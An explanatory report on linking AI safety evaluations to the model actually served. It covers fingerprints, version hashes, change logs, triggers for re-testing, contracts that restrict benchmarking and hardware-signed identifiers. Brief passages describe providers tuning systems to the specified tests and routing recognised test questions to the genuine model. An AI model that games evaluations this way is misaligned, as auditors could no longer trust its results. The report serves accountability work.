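OpenAI used to offer a more direct signal, a "system fingerprint" returned with each answer to identify the setup that produced it. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these over two months, always with the same prompt, settings and account. One dated snapshot of GPT-4.1 returned 163 different fingerprints, and the most common appeared only 8.4% of the time. The changes might reflect only different hardware, so they don't prove that the model's behaviour changed. But an identifier that changes this often is no use for matching a result to a system. OpenAI has since marked the field as deprecated.

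### Disclosures that would help

The model host Replicate identifies each version of a model by a content hash, a short code computed from the model's files, which changes whenever the files do. A tester can record the hash with the result and request the same version later, even after newer ones have come out. This is the strongest link between a result and a served model that Abraham and Bucknall found in their sample. It doesn't cover every call, since customers can use the models described on Replicate's *official models* page without specifying a version. Callers also have to trust Replicate to run the version they request.

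Hosts could disclose precision now. Together AI already does so for each model, so the other six hosts have either chosen not to or haven't thought of it.

Eight of the nine developers keep a change log, but they mostly record new models and prices, and only two flag changes that affect safety. A useful log would give every system prompt and filter a version number and date, so that a card could cite them. Anthropic publishes a dated archive of its apps' prompts, and *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) found no comparable archive from the other vendors it studied. It also compared Anthropic's published prompt with a leaked one for five releases, and the leaked text was five to eight times as long, with much more about tools. If the leaks are genuine, a tester who used the published prompt would be testing only part of what the app sends the model.

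Developers can also be more open in their cards about mismatches they already know of. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to specify which tested version, if any, was identical to the released one and, if none was, to estimate how much the versions' capabilities differ.

### When a change should lead to new tests

Rules often require action after a "material" or "substantial" change without defining either word. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers in their place:

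| Trigger | Example | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift in benchmark scores or refusals, or a new dangerous ability | Full re-evaluation |
| Drift | Answers to a large fixed set of prompts move beyond a set distance | Updated documentation |
| Component | A new system prompt, filter, router, tool or reasoning budget | A dated entry in a log |

The component trigger is the most useful because the provider always knows when it has changed a prompt, while the other triggers depend on someone running tests. But a log entry alone is too weak a response to some of these changes. If an edit to the claude.ai system prompt undid the prompt's benefit in self-harm conversations, Anthropic would have to publish a log entry, but nobody would have to re-test unless someone had already noticed the drop in performance. Any change to a prompt or filter should therefore also trigger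 a short, fixed set of safety tests.

Such a run doesn't have to be large. By the formula used to compare an app with an API, about 280 requests before the change and 280 after give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in harmful answers from 1% to 5%. But weekly tests at the usual 5% significance level have about a 93% chance of producing at least one false alarm within a year. A threshold of 0.1% lowers that chance to about 5% but requires more requests per test.

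The researchers call their thresholds illustrative, and they expect providers to tune their systems to whatever tests the rules specify. Changing the test questions regularly, or letting approved outsiders keep some private, would make this tuning harder.

### Contracts that restrict outside testing

Outsiders who run such checks may be breaking their contract. Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine developers as restricting benchmarking. Cohere explicitly forbids using its service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". The other five, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI, forbid using their services to build competing products, a ban that a company could stretch to cover benchmarking. Together AI's terms also prohibit benchmarking, although it discloses more about precision than any other host in the study.

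The count of six includes vague clauses as well as outright bans, so it probably overstates how often the contracts stop anyone. The researchers' only example of enforcement is from July 2025, when Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. Press reports mentioned benchmarking as one of the concerns, but OpenAI is a direct competitor, so the case is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a university. Plenty of outsiders publish tests of these companies' models. Still, a researcher with a damaging result has to consider that the company might close the account, and a small group can't easily take that risk.

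The proposed remedy is a legal safe harbour for people who test in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, they might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a fixed period. The ban on commercial purposes would be a mistake if regulators read it strictly, because it could exclude security firms such as Trend Micro, which ran the prefill tests on ten models. Testers should notify the provider only after the test, because a provider that knows which account is testing can treat it differently.

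### What a signed identifier would and would not prove

Every identifier described so far requires trusting the provider. A digital signature would improve on this, because only the holder of a secret key can produce one and anyone can check it. The forum post on Gemini proposes that providers return a signed field with each answer, naming the model, prompt, filters and route that produced it. The signature would prove that the provider made the statement, so the provider couldn't later deny making it, but it wouldn't prove that the statement was true.

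This requires the provider to run the model inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer whose hardware can certify what software it is running. The provider commits to the weights and settings when the system starts, and the hardware ties the signing key to them. If anything covered by the commitment changes, the signed report changes too. Ristea and Mavroudis consider cost the main obstacle, because commercial AI services would need suitable hardware and a system for managing keys. The forum post's author thinks the technology is already available at low overhead, and that the obstacle is the lack of any requirement to use it.

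Outside testing can't fully replace this. A method like Parikh's works without the provider's help, but a provider that recognises the questions could send them to the genuine model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines such tricks, including using a substitute model for only a random share of requests.

Even a signature backed by hardware would cover only what the provider includes in it. For example, a signed hash of the weights would have been the same before and after Anthropic introduced its new browsing safeguards. The signature also can't show that the system is safe or that the developer tested it well. It links an answer to a published result only if the system card contains the same identifier.

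The identifier also has to stay the same through changes that don't matter. If a system prompt includes today's date, a hash of the full text will change every day, so the provider should sign the template and list the parts that vary. Otherwise customers would keep seeing new identifiers, as they did with OpenAI's fingerprints, and would soon stop checking them.

Outside evaluators who test a model before release would gain the most. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, could record the identifier of the system it tested and compare it with the one the public service returns on launch day. The developer would not have to publish its weights, prompt or filters.
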